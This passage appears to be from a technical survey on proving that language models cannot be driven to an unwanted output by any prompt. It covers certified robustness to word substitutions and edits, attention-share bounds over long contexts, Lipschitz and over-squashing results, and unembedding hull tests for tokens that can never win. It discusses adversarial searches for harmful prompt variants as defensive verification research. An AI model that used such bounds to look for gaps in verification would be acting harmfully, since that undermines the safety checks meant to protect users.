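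The table also assumes equally fine cells at every position, but a good implementation would split unevenly. If the token at one position barely affects the margin, the whole vocabulary can stay in one cell there. With cells of 1,000 tokens at the other two positions, the count then drops from 130,000 to about 2,600. A token could have this little effect if a long fixed context leaves the free tokens little attention weight.

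### Certificates for synonyms

The first proofs about discrete changes to text date from 2019 and concern synonyms. Jia and colleagues allowed every word in a text to change at once. Each word could become any of up to eight close neighbours in a space of word vectors built to keep antonyms apart, as long as a language model did not assign the result a much lower probability than the original. The median review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, had 10³¹ variants.

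They drew a box around the allowed vectors for each word, passed it through the network with interval rules, and trained the networks to keep the resulting bounds tight. The best one, a convolutional network, classified 74.2% of reviews correctly with a proof that no variant changed the answer. A genetic algorithm that searched for harmful variants left its accuracy at 75.0%, so the bounds left few robust reviews uncertified. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, whereas the search took over three hours.

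Without the special training, the same kind of network had a certified accuracy of 0.1%, but the training lowered its accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%. A model with an attention step between the two sentences reached 72.4%.

A layer processed each word before the box was drawn, and it learned to arrange the word vectors so that the box fitted their hull more closely. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, Jia and colleagues could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% on their development data.

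A median review has 10³¹ variants, more than the number of six-token prompts in GPT-2's vocabulary. So the obstacle to a proof is how much the inputs differ, rather than how many there are. Each word had at most eight substitutes out of a vocabulary of 50,000, and Jia and colleagues chose substitutes that should not affect the answer. Training could therefore teach the network to ignore the changes. A useful model can't ignore arbitrary tokens, but we only need to show that the unwanted output never appears, even if the model's output changes.

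### A hull for a limited number of changes

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed at most δ substitutions and used a hull instead of a box. A box around each position would also include texts in which every word has changed.

They write the whole text as one long vector x and list the vectors p₁, p₂, … of all texts that differ from it by one change. For larger δ there are too many texts to list, so they stretch each change by a factor of δ and take the hull of x and the points

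x + δ(pᵢ − x)

This hull contains every text with δ changes at different positions, because such a text equals x plus the sum of its δ separate changes, which is the average of the corresponding stretched points. The number of corners therefore grows only with the number of single changes. However, the hull also contains changes that are δ times too large.

The first layer's bounds on this hull are exact, because an affine map followed by a nondecreasing function reaches its extremes at the hull's corners. For later layers, the method uses boxes. The networks had one convolutional layer and a few fully connected layers.

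Huang, Stanforth and colleagues could check the results on SST by trying every text with up to three changes. Synonym substitutions gave at most 5,136 texts per sentence, and typing errors, which replaced a character with a neighbour on the keyboard, gave up to 1,436,026. The table shows the percentage of sentences each network still classified correctly, first after an automatic search for a harmful change and then after a check of every change.

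| Training | Typos, after search | Typos, all checked | Synonyms, after search | Synonyms, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.5 | 10.3 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| On examples found by the search | 74.9 | 25.8 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| On interval bounds | 73.1 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

The second row shows the risk of relying on search. The network had learned to resist the changes that the search finds, so its accuracy against typos appeared to be 74.9%, but for about half of all sentences, the search missed a change that made the network fail.

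Interval bounds remained loose for networks without special training, partly because of the distance between the vectors of words with similar meanings. Using vectors that place synonyms closer together increased the number of examples the bounds could verify by up to 33.2%.

Depth is also a problem for intervals. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval certificate for BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers. DeepT, the zonotope verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, does better on smaller transformers and was the first to certify transformers on long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. It certified a high share of texts for which checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

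The allowed changes have not become much broader since. *S-GBT* (2026) still defines a word's substitutes as its k nearest neighbours within a fixed distance.

### Inserted, deleted and repeated words

Unlike a substitution, an insertion or deletion shifts all later words, which changes the position vectors added to their embeddings. This is a minor difficulty for a single block of free tokens, because there are only k + 1 possible lengths and a verifier can handle each one separately. The difficulty is greater when the prompter may scatter tokens through the text.

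*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) lets the user define the allowed edits as small programs, each with a limit on how often it may apply. An LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time and passes a summary forward, so the verifier can keep separate bounds on the summary for each number of edits used so far.

A transformer has no such summary, since each position looks back at all earlier ones. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, solve this for a single layer by computing attention as a running average. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and start with g₁ = q·k₁ and f₁ = v₁. For each further token i,

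gᵢ = log(exp(gᵢ₋₁) + exp(q·kᵢ))

fᵢ = fᵢ₋₁ + (vᵢ − fᵢ₋₁) σ(q·kᵢ − gᵢ₋₁)

Here g is the logarithm of the total unnormalised weight of the tokens read so far, and f is the attention output for those tokens. After the last token, f equals the usual softmax average.

This version helps because it accounts for the limit on edits. Suppose the text is "A B", the only synonyms are "a" for "A" and "b" for "B", and the prompter makes exactly one substitution. The possible texts are "a B" and "A b". A box around all the stored keys would also include "a b", which has two substitutions. With the running average, the verifier can keep the zero-edit and one-edit cases separate until it has read the second word. The verifier also stores words and positions separately, to handle edits that shift later words. If someone deletes "to" from "to the", the verifier adds the vector for the first position to the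 embedding of "the".

The resulting verifier, ARC-Tran, can in principle handle any such combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, but the published test allows only up to two repeated words and two synonyms per sentence, with no deletions. The tested model has one layer with two attention heads and no normalisation, and it classifies film reviews from SST2, the two-label version of SST.

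After training with ARC-Tran's bounds, the model had an accuracy of 79.19% on unmodified sentences. It was correct on every allowed variant for 72.71% of sentences, and ARC-Tran certified 64.80%, so for about 8% of sentences the model was correct on every variant but ARC-Tran couldn't prove it. With normal training, the model was correct on every variant for 63.32% of sentences, but ARC-Tran certified only 9.06%.

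### Regions fitted to sentences

Casadio and colleagues cover rewordings of a whole sentence, which may differ in length and structure. An embedding function turns each sentence into a single vector. They draw a region around the vectors of a sentence and its rewordings, then verify that a classifier gives the same label everywhere inside it. One of their examples is a classifier that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

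The hull would be the ideal region, but Casadio and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute precisely in many dimensions. They use a box instead and rotate it to fit the points more closely. In the four-token example, rotating the box by 45 degrees makes it identical to the hull. Real embeddings will not fit a box so exactly, but these boxes were still easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain new rewordings. Both their size and their shape contributed to the improvement.

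They checked the regions with Marabou, a complete verifier. Marabou's proofs cover the classifier, which takes the sentence vector as input, so they hold for a new sentence only if the embedding function places it inside the region. The embedding function may also wrongly place a sentence such as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" among the questions about being human, and the proof would then guarantee the wrong label.

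A claim about free tokens requires a region that contains the vectors of all Vᵏ prompts. Collecting examples can't establish that a region contains them all, because the vectors of an unsampled prompt may lie outside it.

### Training the embeddings to be close

Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, instead changed the embeddings so that small balls would contain the words of interest. Their models used descriptions of people from census data to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The aim was to prove that gendered words did not affect the prediction.

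They first trained the embeddings to pull gendered words together and push unrelated words away, then froze them and trained a transformer on top. The vocabulary had 30,522 tokens, but each embedding had only 8 numbers. They used zonotopes to compute the largest radius by which every word's embedding could move at once without changing the prediction. A sentence passed if that radius was at least 0.0003, the largest distance they found from "male" or "female" to any of its 50 nearest tokens. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate.

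A model with 8 transformer blocks passed on 90% of 50 test sentences, while one with 10 blocks passed on 12%, although both had an accuracy of 88%. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the deeper model was less fair or harder to verify. A 3-block model that detected toxic comments passed on 50% of its test sentences. Its test used distances between toxic words instead of distances between gendered words.

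The certified regions are tiny. In the 8-block model, no sentence had a radius above 0.001, while the embeddings' coordinates had a range of 3.43. The certificates cover word substitutions only because the training had made the words' vectors nearly identical. When Chen and colleagues left out this step, the distance between "male" and "female" was 0.7581, and no sentence passed.

This approach cannot extend to the whole vocabulary, because a model that gives every token nearly the same vector can't distinguish between inputs. Merging words becomes harmful well before that point. Jia and colleagues considered giving one shared vector to all words linked by chains of allowed substitutions. This would have assigned the same vector to 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

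## Long contexts: when fixed text outweighs the free tokens

Arbitrary tokens are hard to bound because they differ so much from one another, but these differences matter less if the free tokens receive little attention. Attention weights sum to one, so a long fixed context may leave a few free tokens with too little weight to change the next token. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm. For a one-layer transformer, the algorithm can prove that the fixed text "overwhelms" the model, meaning that the next token is the same for every free string up to a set length.

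This claim is stronger than showing that one particular output is unreachable. If the fixed text outweighs the free tokens, the model can produce only one next token, which rules out all the others.

### The free tokens' share of attention

Take one attention head and assume that the last token of the input is fixed, like the marker that opens the model's turn in a chat product. The next token depends on what this last position attends to. Suppose there are n fixed tokens and k free ones, and all scaled scores lie between −B and B. The free tokens get the most attention if each of them scores B and each fixed token scores −B. Their share is then

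k·e^B / (k·e^B + n·e^(−B))

With 1,000 fixed tokens, the largest possible share of 10 free tokens is about 7% at B = 1 and 97% at B = 4. The table gives this maximum for longer contexts.

| B | 1,000 fixed tokens | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 35% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 97% | 75% | 23% | 2.9% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

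Each time B increases by 1, the context must be 7.4 times as long to keep the share the same. Keeping the share below 1% requires about 7,300 fixed tokens at B = 1, 3 million at B = 4 and 9 billion at B = 8. A head with 64 dimensions can reach B = 8 if its query and key entries can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A long context therefore helps only if the verifier can bound the scores tightly.

The verifier knows the fixed text, so it can use separate limits for fixed and free tokens. In the first layer of a GPT model, it can compute the scores of the fixed tokens exactly and find the highest score of a free token by trying all V tokens at each free position.

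One fixed token with a high score can outweigh thousands of others. Many language models give much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If B is 4 for all other tokens, adding a fixed sink with a score of 10 cuts the largest share of attention the free tokens can get from 97% to 2.4%. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from mixing too much, and predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. That would help a verifier in the heads that have sinks, but the heads that read the user's text remain difficult.

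### From a share to a certificate

Suppose the free tokens cannot change the scores or values of the fixed ones. Let a be the attention output computed from the fixed tokens alone, b the weighted average of the free tokens' values, and β the free tokens' share. The attention output is then

(1 − β)a + βb = a + β(b − a)

so the free tokens move it by at most β times the distance from a to the furthest free value. Suppose the unwanted token is 2 logits behind its rival when there are no free tokens, and that giving all the attention to the worst free token would raise this margin by 20. If the logits depend linearly on the attention output, the margin is at most −2 + 20β. With a share of 7% the limit is −0.6, which proves absence. With 35% it is 5, and the proof fails.

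Stambler and colleagues have to do more because their model normalises each coordinate across all positions, whereas a GPT model normalises the vector at each position separately. A single free token in their model therefore slightly changes every vector in the text. The model also has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other.

The algorithm first bounds the normalisation. The mean of a coordinate over the text is a sum of known entries and k unknown ones, divided by the length. Each unknown entry lies between the lowest and highest values the coordinate takes in the vocabulary. With 10 free tokens in a text of about 1,000, the mean can vary by only 1% of that spread. A similar calculation bounds the variance. Together, these bounds limit the factor by which normalisation multiplies each coordinate and the constant it adds. In later steps, the algorithm lets these factors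 and constants vary independently of the tokens, which is sound because it only adds cases.

Next, it bounds the score at every position over all allowed factors and constants. At the free positions, the bound also covers all tokens. It bounds each product of a query entry and a key entry with intervals, which are looser than the planes described earlier.

The third step computes the share bound, using separate limits for each position. The algorithm sums the exponentials of the highest scores at the free positions, does the same for the lowest scores at the fixed positions, and computes the free tokens' largest share from the two sums.

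The algorithm then turns the shares into a worst-case deviation W, an upper limit on how much any logit can differ between two allowed inputs. Attention contributes to W through the values of the free tokens, changes in the total share of the fixed ones, and the effect of normalisation on their values. The feed-forward part and the residual connection also contribute, because normalisation changes the vector they receive at the last position. The algorithm adds these contributions and multiplies the sum by the largest factor by which the unembedding matrix can enlarge a change.

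Finally, it runs the model on one allowed input and measures the gap between the top two logits. If W is less than half this gap, the same token has the highest logit for every allowed input, because its logit falls by at most W and every other logit rises by at most W.

The running time grows roughly with the square of the number of fixed tokens and the cube of the number of free ones. Each run covers only one total length, so proving a claim about all strings of up to ten free tokens requires a separate run for each length.

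One can also use W to prove that a token is never produced, even when the output varies. A token whose logit is more than 2W below the top logit on the sample input can never become the top token. The tokens within 2W of the top therefore over-approximate the set of reachable outputs. This weaker claim is more useful for a chatbot, because its next token has to depend on the user's message, but it might still never emit a particular token.

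### Gaps in the published bound

The published bound for arbitrary free tokens is not fully proved. The proof bounds the change in each fixed token's weight by the change in their total weight. But normalisation also changes the fixed tokens' scores, so weight can move from one to another while the total stays the same. The printed formula also multiplies the effect of normalisation on the fixed values by the free tokens' share, whereas the proof uses the fixed tokens' share, which is close to 1 in the cases that matter. Both errors can make W too small. Adding larger terms could repair them but would loosen the bound. Neither problem would arise in the first layer of a model that normalises each position separately.

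Stambler and colleagues have a second algorithm for when the free string can be any reordering of one known passage. Reordering does not change the mean or variance of any coordinate across the text, so normalisation becomes a known constant. The feed-forward part and the residual connection then contribute nothing to W, and both errors disappear. The printed formula for this case leaves the value matrix out of one term, although the proof of the general bound includes it. The certificates below therefore depend on whether the code includes the matrix.

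To bound the free tokens' share, this second algorithm looks for the reordering that gives them the most total weight. It uses a linear programme that includes each token exactly once, because choosing the best token for each position separately could repeat tokens. Stambler and colleagues present the result as a bound, but it is exact, because the best solution to an assignment problem of this kind is always a real reordering.

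### The experiment

Stambler and colleagues ran the second algorithm on a one-layer transformer with an embedding size of 512, which they had trained on AG News, a collection of news articles. The fixed strings had up to 500 tokens. Some were random tokens, some were sentences from the AG News test set, and some repeated the phrase "what is it". The last token was always a question mark.

The free strings were reorderings of one of two passages, two and a half lines from *Hamlet* or a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. The algorithm proved that overwhelming occurs for some combinations, including the *Hamlet* passage with the repeated phrase. The 24 words of that passage have more than 10²¹ different orders, too many to run individually. These are still far fewer than all strings of that length, because the words are known in advance.

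Reorderings are also an unusually easy case for this model. It has no causal mask, so token order affects attention only through the position encoding, which in this model changes only the attention scores. Without the encoding, every reordering would give exactly the same logits. The certificates therefore prove that the position encoding does not change the next token, but not that the next token would stay the same if the free tokens were replaced with different ones. The algorithm makes little use of this symmetry and still needs the free tokens' share to be small, so it might prove more about reorderings if it directly compared the same words in two orders.

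The bound on W generally fell as the fixed string grew, but it fell steadily only for the repeated phrase. The bound changed little below about 180 tokens, then dropped sharply at that length and again at about 350 tokens. The share formula predicts a smooth decline, so the drops probably have another cause, perhaps the position encoding.

A proof about the next token does not automatically extend to later tokens. To test whether the proofs would continue to succeed, Stambler and colleagues let the model continue writing, added each new token to the fixed string and ran the algorithm again. With the *Hamlet* passage and a fixed string of random tokens or the repeated phrase, the bound stayed mostly constant and the proofs continued to succeed. With the longer passage and with the news sentences, the bound rose to a peak after a few tokens and the proofs stopped succeeding. Even then, the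 model may still have ignored the order of the free tokens.

### Lipschitz constants of attention

Stambler and colleagues say that their method extends to several layers using Lipschitz constants, but that the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful in practice. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole stack, so 12 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 4,096.

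Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Their proof sets the vector at one position to zero, so that this position attends equally to all others. A small change to the vector then shifts attention towards some of the others, and the further apart those lie, the faster the output changes. They propose a variant that scores positions by distance instead of inner product. Its constant is finite and grows at most with the logarithm of the length if one measures changes by their largest entry. This variant doesn't help with a model that already uses inner products.

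Normalisation keeps the inputs of attention within a bounded region, where attention's Lipschitz constant is finite. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) prove that this constant grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the length of the text, and that the worst case does grow this fast at realistic lengths.

The constant grows with length, even though the influence of each token is supposed to shrink, because the constant covers the outputs at all positions together. If all n positions attend to one token, moving that token moves all n outputs by the same amount, and the Euclidean length of the combined change is √n times the length of one change. Only the last position determines the next token, but in a deep model its output depends on the outputs of earlier layers at all the other positions.

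Castin and colleagues also measured the constant at particular inputs of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly with the fourth root of the length on ordinary text, and with the square root on inputs built to be sensitive. It could grow faster still in the trained GPT-2, apparently because longer texts had larger vectors.

The worst-case constant keeps growing with √n until n is about e^(2c), where c depends on how large the scores can get. Beyond that, dilution limits the constant, because a second bound applies that does not depend on length. Castin and colleagues put c between 100 and 1,000 for GPT-2 and BERT. Even at the lower end, dilution would begin to help only at about 10⁸⁶ tokens. This result concerns arbitrary vectors of realistic size. The vectors that real tokens produce may have much smaller scores, but a verifier would have to prove that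 in every layer.

A local Lipschitz constant, which applies only near one input, can be much smaller. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reviews several such bounds. The bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) uses the actual attention weights and becomes small when nearly all the attention goes to a single position, so it suits heads with a strong sink. But a local constant covers only small changes to the embeddings, and replacing a free token changes its embedding by a large amount.

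### How influence spreads through the layers

In a deeper model, free tokens affect the last position directly through attention in each layer, and also through changes that earlier layers have made. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) keeps these effects apart in a theorem about adding padding to a prompt, and the same reasoning applies to free tokens. Let ηᵢ be the largest change in the relevant vectors after layer i, Kᵢ the layer's Lipschitz constant, and εᵢ the change that the added tokens cause directly in that layer. Then

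ηᵢ ≤ Kᵢ ηᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ

If every ε is 0.01 and every K is 1.1, the limit after 12 layers is 0.21. If every K is 2, the limit is 41. Because of the residual connection, the usual bound on K is 1 plus the constant of the rest of the layer, so the bound always exceeds 1. The theorem takes the constants as given, and finding small ones for a trained model is the hard part. The section after next discusses training models to have small constants.

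Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, work out how the total effect depends on length. They consider a transformer with L layers and a causal mask, and change K of the n tokens but not the last one. The output then moves by at most

K·C·(ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the model. In the first layer, a changed token has a weight of at most about 1/j at position j, so the vector there changes by a similar amount. In the second layer, position j averages over all these slightly changed vectors. The sum of 1/w over the positions w up to j is about ln j, so the change is now about (ln j)/j. Every further layer adds another logarithm. The table shows the factor (ln n)^(L−1)/n.

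| Layers | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |

For any fixed depth, the factor tends to zero as the context grows, but with 12 layers it falls below 1 only at about 5 × 10¹⁷ tokens. Qiao and colleagues also construct transformers of every depth whose outputs change at this rate, so no bound that holds for all transformers can have a better dependence on length.

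The construction changes the first token, and every later position can pass on the effect of that change. A typical chat product has the opposite order, with a long system prompt followed by a few free tokens. The free tokens cannot affect the system prompt's positions, so only the last few positions can pass on their influence. Applying the proof to this order removes the logarithms and gives a bound proportional to k/n at any depth.

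The constant C remains a problem even then. If the scores can lie between −S and S, each layer contributes a factor of e^(2S) to C, which is about 3,000 for S = 4. Over 12 layers, these factors alone multiply to more than 10⁴¹. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and a model without normalisation. The size of C does not matter for Qiao and colleagues' purpose, which was to show what a single transformer cannot compute on inputs of unlimited length.

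Some other theorems, including some about deeper models, also don't give a length at which a particular trained model becomes insensitive to its free tokens. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that if a token repeats often enough, the vector at the last repetition approaches the vector the token has on its own, at any depth. Stambler and colleagues prove a similar limit for one layer without position encoding, in which the repeated token outweighs the free ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many long binary inputs for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an algorithm that computes a useful bound on the length at which a trained model with several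 layers becomes insensitive to its free tokens.

### Over-squashing in real models

Large models lose track of individual tokens in some long texts. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last element of a sequence of ones that ended in a zero. It began to answer "one" at about 300 elements. It did considerably better when the zero was at the start and it was asked for the first element.

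Barbero and colleagues connect such errors with over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks for the loss of information at a bottleneck. In a transformer, everything that affects the next token must reach the vector at the last position. An early token can reach it along many paths through intermediate positions, but a late token has only a few. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) restates their bound on a token's influence as an attention-weighted sum over these paths, times a constant that grows with every layer. The bound applies to a derivative, the effect of an infinitesimal change to one embedding. It would cover replacing one token with another only if it held at every point on the line between their embeddings.

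They also prove that a model can become unable to distinguish a sequence from a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the influence of the position encoding fades with distance, the final vectors of the two approach each other as the sequence grows. Once the difference is too small for the number format to represent, the model must give the same answer to both.

The Gemini results are weak evidence that long texts make short prompts harmless. Gemini did much better when Barbero and colleagues added a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one and that the model should check carefully, so a short piece of added text did change the output. Replacing the run of ones with alternating ones and zeros also helped, so the failure depended on the repetitive content as well as the length.

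### When a longer context makes the proof harder

Hard attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, so a longer fixed text does not by itself limit the influence of the free tokens. A free token that scores higher than every fixed token gets all the attention, whether the fixed text has ten tokens or a million. If some fixed token scores higher than every possible free token, the free tokens get no attention, even when the fixed text is short.

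*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) uses this second effect. For any hard-attention transformer and any sufficiently long input, one can fix a small fraction of the symbols so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the others, regardless of input length. The proof fixes symbols that capture the attention of the first layer's heads, then removes that layer and repeats the argument on the next. The content of the fixed text therefore matters more than its length. Real models use softmax, which behaves much like hard attention when one score is far above the rest.

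A useful long-context model needs such scores because, to find one relevant word in a long document, a head must give that word a large weight despite the many other tokens. If n other tokens all score 0, a token needs a score of ln n to get half the attention, which is 6.9 for a thousand other tokens and 13.8 for a million. If a head can do this with a free token, the share bound is large because the true share is large, and no tighter analysis of that head's attention weights will make it small.

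Designers are also trying to prevent dilution. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero, so that the few relevant tokens keep their influence as the text grows. This removes the dilution that a share bound relies on. It might still help a verifier, because free tokens whose scores are provably too low would have no influence through an attention head that uses this function.

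How much computation the proof needs depends on whether the fixed text comes before or after the free tokens. In a GPT model, the verifier can compute the vectors for text before the free tokens once, by running the model, but it must bound the vectors for text after them at every position in every layer. If the free tokens are a short question before a 100,000-token document, and the model has 12 layers and 768 numbers per position, the verifier must bound about 900 million numbers, counting only layer outputs. Each head also computes about five billion scores between pairs of positions in the document, and from the second layer on, both the query and the key in each pair may be uncertain.

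## Tokens that the last layer rules out for every prompt

The bounds in the previous sections loosen with every layer they pass through. One kind of certificate avoids this by ignoring all the layers before the last. The model computes the logits by multiplying the final hidden vector h by the unembedding matrix. If no possible vector h would give a token the highest logit, then that token can't have the highest logit after any prompt, however long. The test uses only the unembedding matrix, so it works on full-size models.

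### A token inside the hull of the others

Each token t has an output vector wₜ, which is its row of the unembedding matrix. If the model adds no constants, or bias terms, to the logits, the logit of t is wₜ·h. Suppose that the output vector of a token y is a weighted average of the other tokens' output vectors:

w_y = Σₜ λₜwₜ, with every λₜ ≥ 0 and Σₜ λₜ = 1

The logit of y is then the same weighted average of the other logits. It can't exceed the highest of them, so at best y ties with other tokens.

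Geometrically, w_y lies in the convex hull of the other output vectors. If it lies outside the hull, a plane separates it from the others, and y has the highest logit when h is perpendicular to that plane and points to w_y's side. So the hull test is exact as long as h can be any vector.

Suppose four tokens have output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth has (0.2, 0.2). The fifth vector is a weighted average of the other four, with weights 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15. For any h = (h₁, h₂), the highest logit among the first four tokens is the larger of |h₁| and |h₂|. The fifth token's logit is 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂, which is at most 0.4 times that value. It therefore never wins, and ties only at h = (0, 0), where every logit is zero. If its output vector were (0.6, 0.6), it would lie outside the convex hull of the other four and win at h = (1, 1), where its logit would be 1.2 and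 the highest of the others would be 1.

The weights are a complete proof that anyone can check by multiplying and adding. A short proof like this always exists when the last layer rules out a token for every prompt, although claims that an output can't occur may not have short proofs in general.

### From "stolen probability" to an exact test

The geometry goes back at least to the 1960s. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) applied it to language models and proved that, for any token inside the hull, some token on the hull is always at least as probable. The paper describes the tokens on the hull as stealing probability from the token inside.

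They looked for the effect in small recurrent models whose output vectors had 50, 100 or 200 dimensions. The standard algorithm for computing hulls was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate one. In one 50-dimensional model, they took the 500 words classified as interior that reached the highest probabilities on the training text. Their maximum probabilities averaged 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the corresponding words not classified as interior.

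The approximate algorithm flagged between 2,009 and 6,155 words per model, but these counts don't measure how common the effect is, because Demeter and colleagues set the algorithm's tolerance to the lowest value that flagged at least 1,000 words. They also checked its accuracy only in ten or fewer dimensions.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced this with an exact answer. They call a token unargmaxable if it can never have the highest logit. Their method first searches for an h that gives token y the highest logit, starting from h = w_y because the inner product of a vector with itself tends to be large. If another token i has the highest logit, the method reflects h across the plane where the logits of y and i are equal. This puts y's logit above i's, but a third token's logit may be higher than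 both, so the method repeats the step up to 2,500 times.

In the example, the search for the fifth token starts at (0.2, 0.2), where (1, 0) has a higher logit. Reflection moves h to about (−0.08, 0.27), where (0, 1) wins instead. The search never succeeds, because no suitable h exists. But a failed search does not prove this, so Grivas and colleagues then use a linear programme. It looks for an h that satisfies, for every other token t,

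(wₜ − w_y)·h + bₜ − b_y < 0

where b stands for the bias terms, if the model has any. Each condition restricts h to one side of a plane, and the programme looks for the largest ball that satisfies all of them. If there is none, y never wins. Grivas and colleagues limited each entry of h to between −100 and 100, since real activations are not arbitrarily large.

Rounding errors can make the solver report that a token never has the highest logit when it sometimes does, which would invalidate a proof of absence. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023), which tests combinations of labels in a similar way, notes that a solver may miss a solution if the region around it is too small. Recomputing the weights λₜ in exact arithmetic rules out this error.

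### What the tests found

Grivas and colleagues tested 7 language models and 143 translation models. None of the language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had an unargmaxable token, and the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Thirteen of the translation models had such tokens, all from a set of 32 models by the Helsinki NLP group that have 512 numbers per output vector and a bias term.

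The affected tokens were mostly single characters, and most of the others were noise, such as runs of accented letters. Only two, "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary", were word stems. Both were rare and arose from quirks of the tokenizer. Testing all 150 models took three days on one 12-core processor, which is very little computation for a claim about every possible prompt.

Grivas and colleagues found that the tokens that were hard to make win were mostly infrequent. Chance also affected how many there were. In three Chinese–English translation models that differed only in their random starting weights, the search left 8, 3 and 366 tokens for the linear programme.

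After the discovery that GPT models are unreliable at repeating certain strange tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", some online posts reported more such tokens in the GPT family. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* used a linear programme and listed several tokens that GPT-2 supposedly can't produce. A later note on the post warns that its code had a bug and that the number of impossible tokens is probably lower than the text suggests. The result of Grivas and colleagues is easier to trust, because for each GPT-2 token their search found a vector at which that token scores highest, which anyone can check.

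*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* tried 3 million random directions for h with the token embeddings of GPT-J, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never came top, including 85 of 133 known strange tokens. The post acknowledges that this is evidence, not proof, that they never can, since a token may come top only in a narrow range of directions. The 510 also included 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. Any working model routinely writes many of these, so random directions are a poor guide to what a model can produce.

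### Why such tokens are rare

In many dimensions, nearly every point in a random cloud is a corner of the cloud's hull. Suppose each output vector has 768 independent, normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and h equals the output vector of y. The logit of y is then about 768. The other logits vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 28, so the highest of 50,000 is only about 117. Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable tokens with 10,000 random vectors in more than about 30 dimensions.

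With a good arrangement, even two dimensions can be enough for any number of tokens, because vectors spaced around a circle are all corners of their hull. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves the stronger result that, with two or more dimensions and any vocabulary size, some choice of weights makes the right token come top with almost exactly the right probability. This result is about the best possible weights, not trained ones. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) derives bounds showing that even a random matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens, and supports them with tests on trained matrices.

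The last layer rules out most rankings of the whole vocabulary, but greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) studies which rankings are possible. With seven tokens and a random three-dimensional matrix, only 352 of the 5,040 rankings are possible, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the vocabulary and the dimension grow. The paper uses this restriction to identify which model produced a ranking. The last layer rarely restricts which token can rank first, so the top token alone doesn't identify the model, and the restriction is of almost no help to a verifier.

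### Newer models and rounded weights

Checks on later models gave similar results. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the code of Grivas and colleagues to two more language models and found no unargmaxable word in either.

*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) studies Llama and Qwen2.5 models whose output weights have been rounded to 8 bits to save memory. Rounding can make two tokens' output vectors identical. Their logits then always tie, and if the software always breaks ties in favour of the same token, the other never appears. When the whole matrix shared one rounding scale, rounding silenced tokens only through such ties. Some of the newly silenced entries were reserved tokens, or padding rows that correspond to no token.

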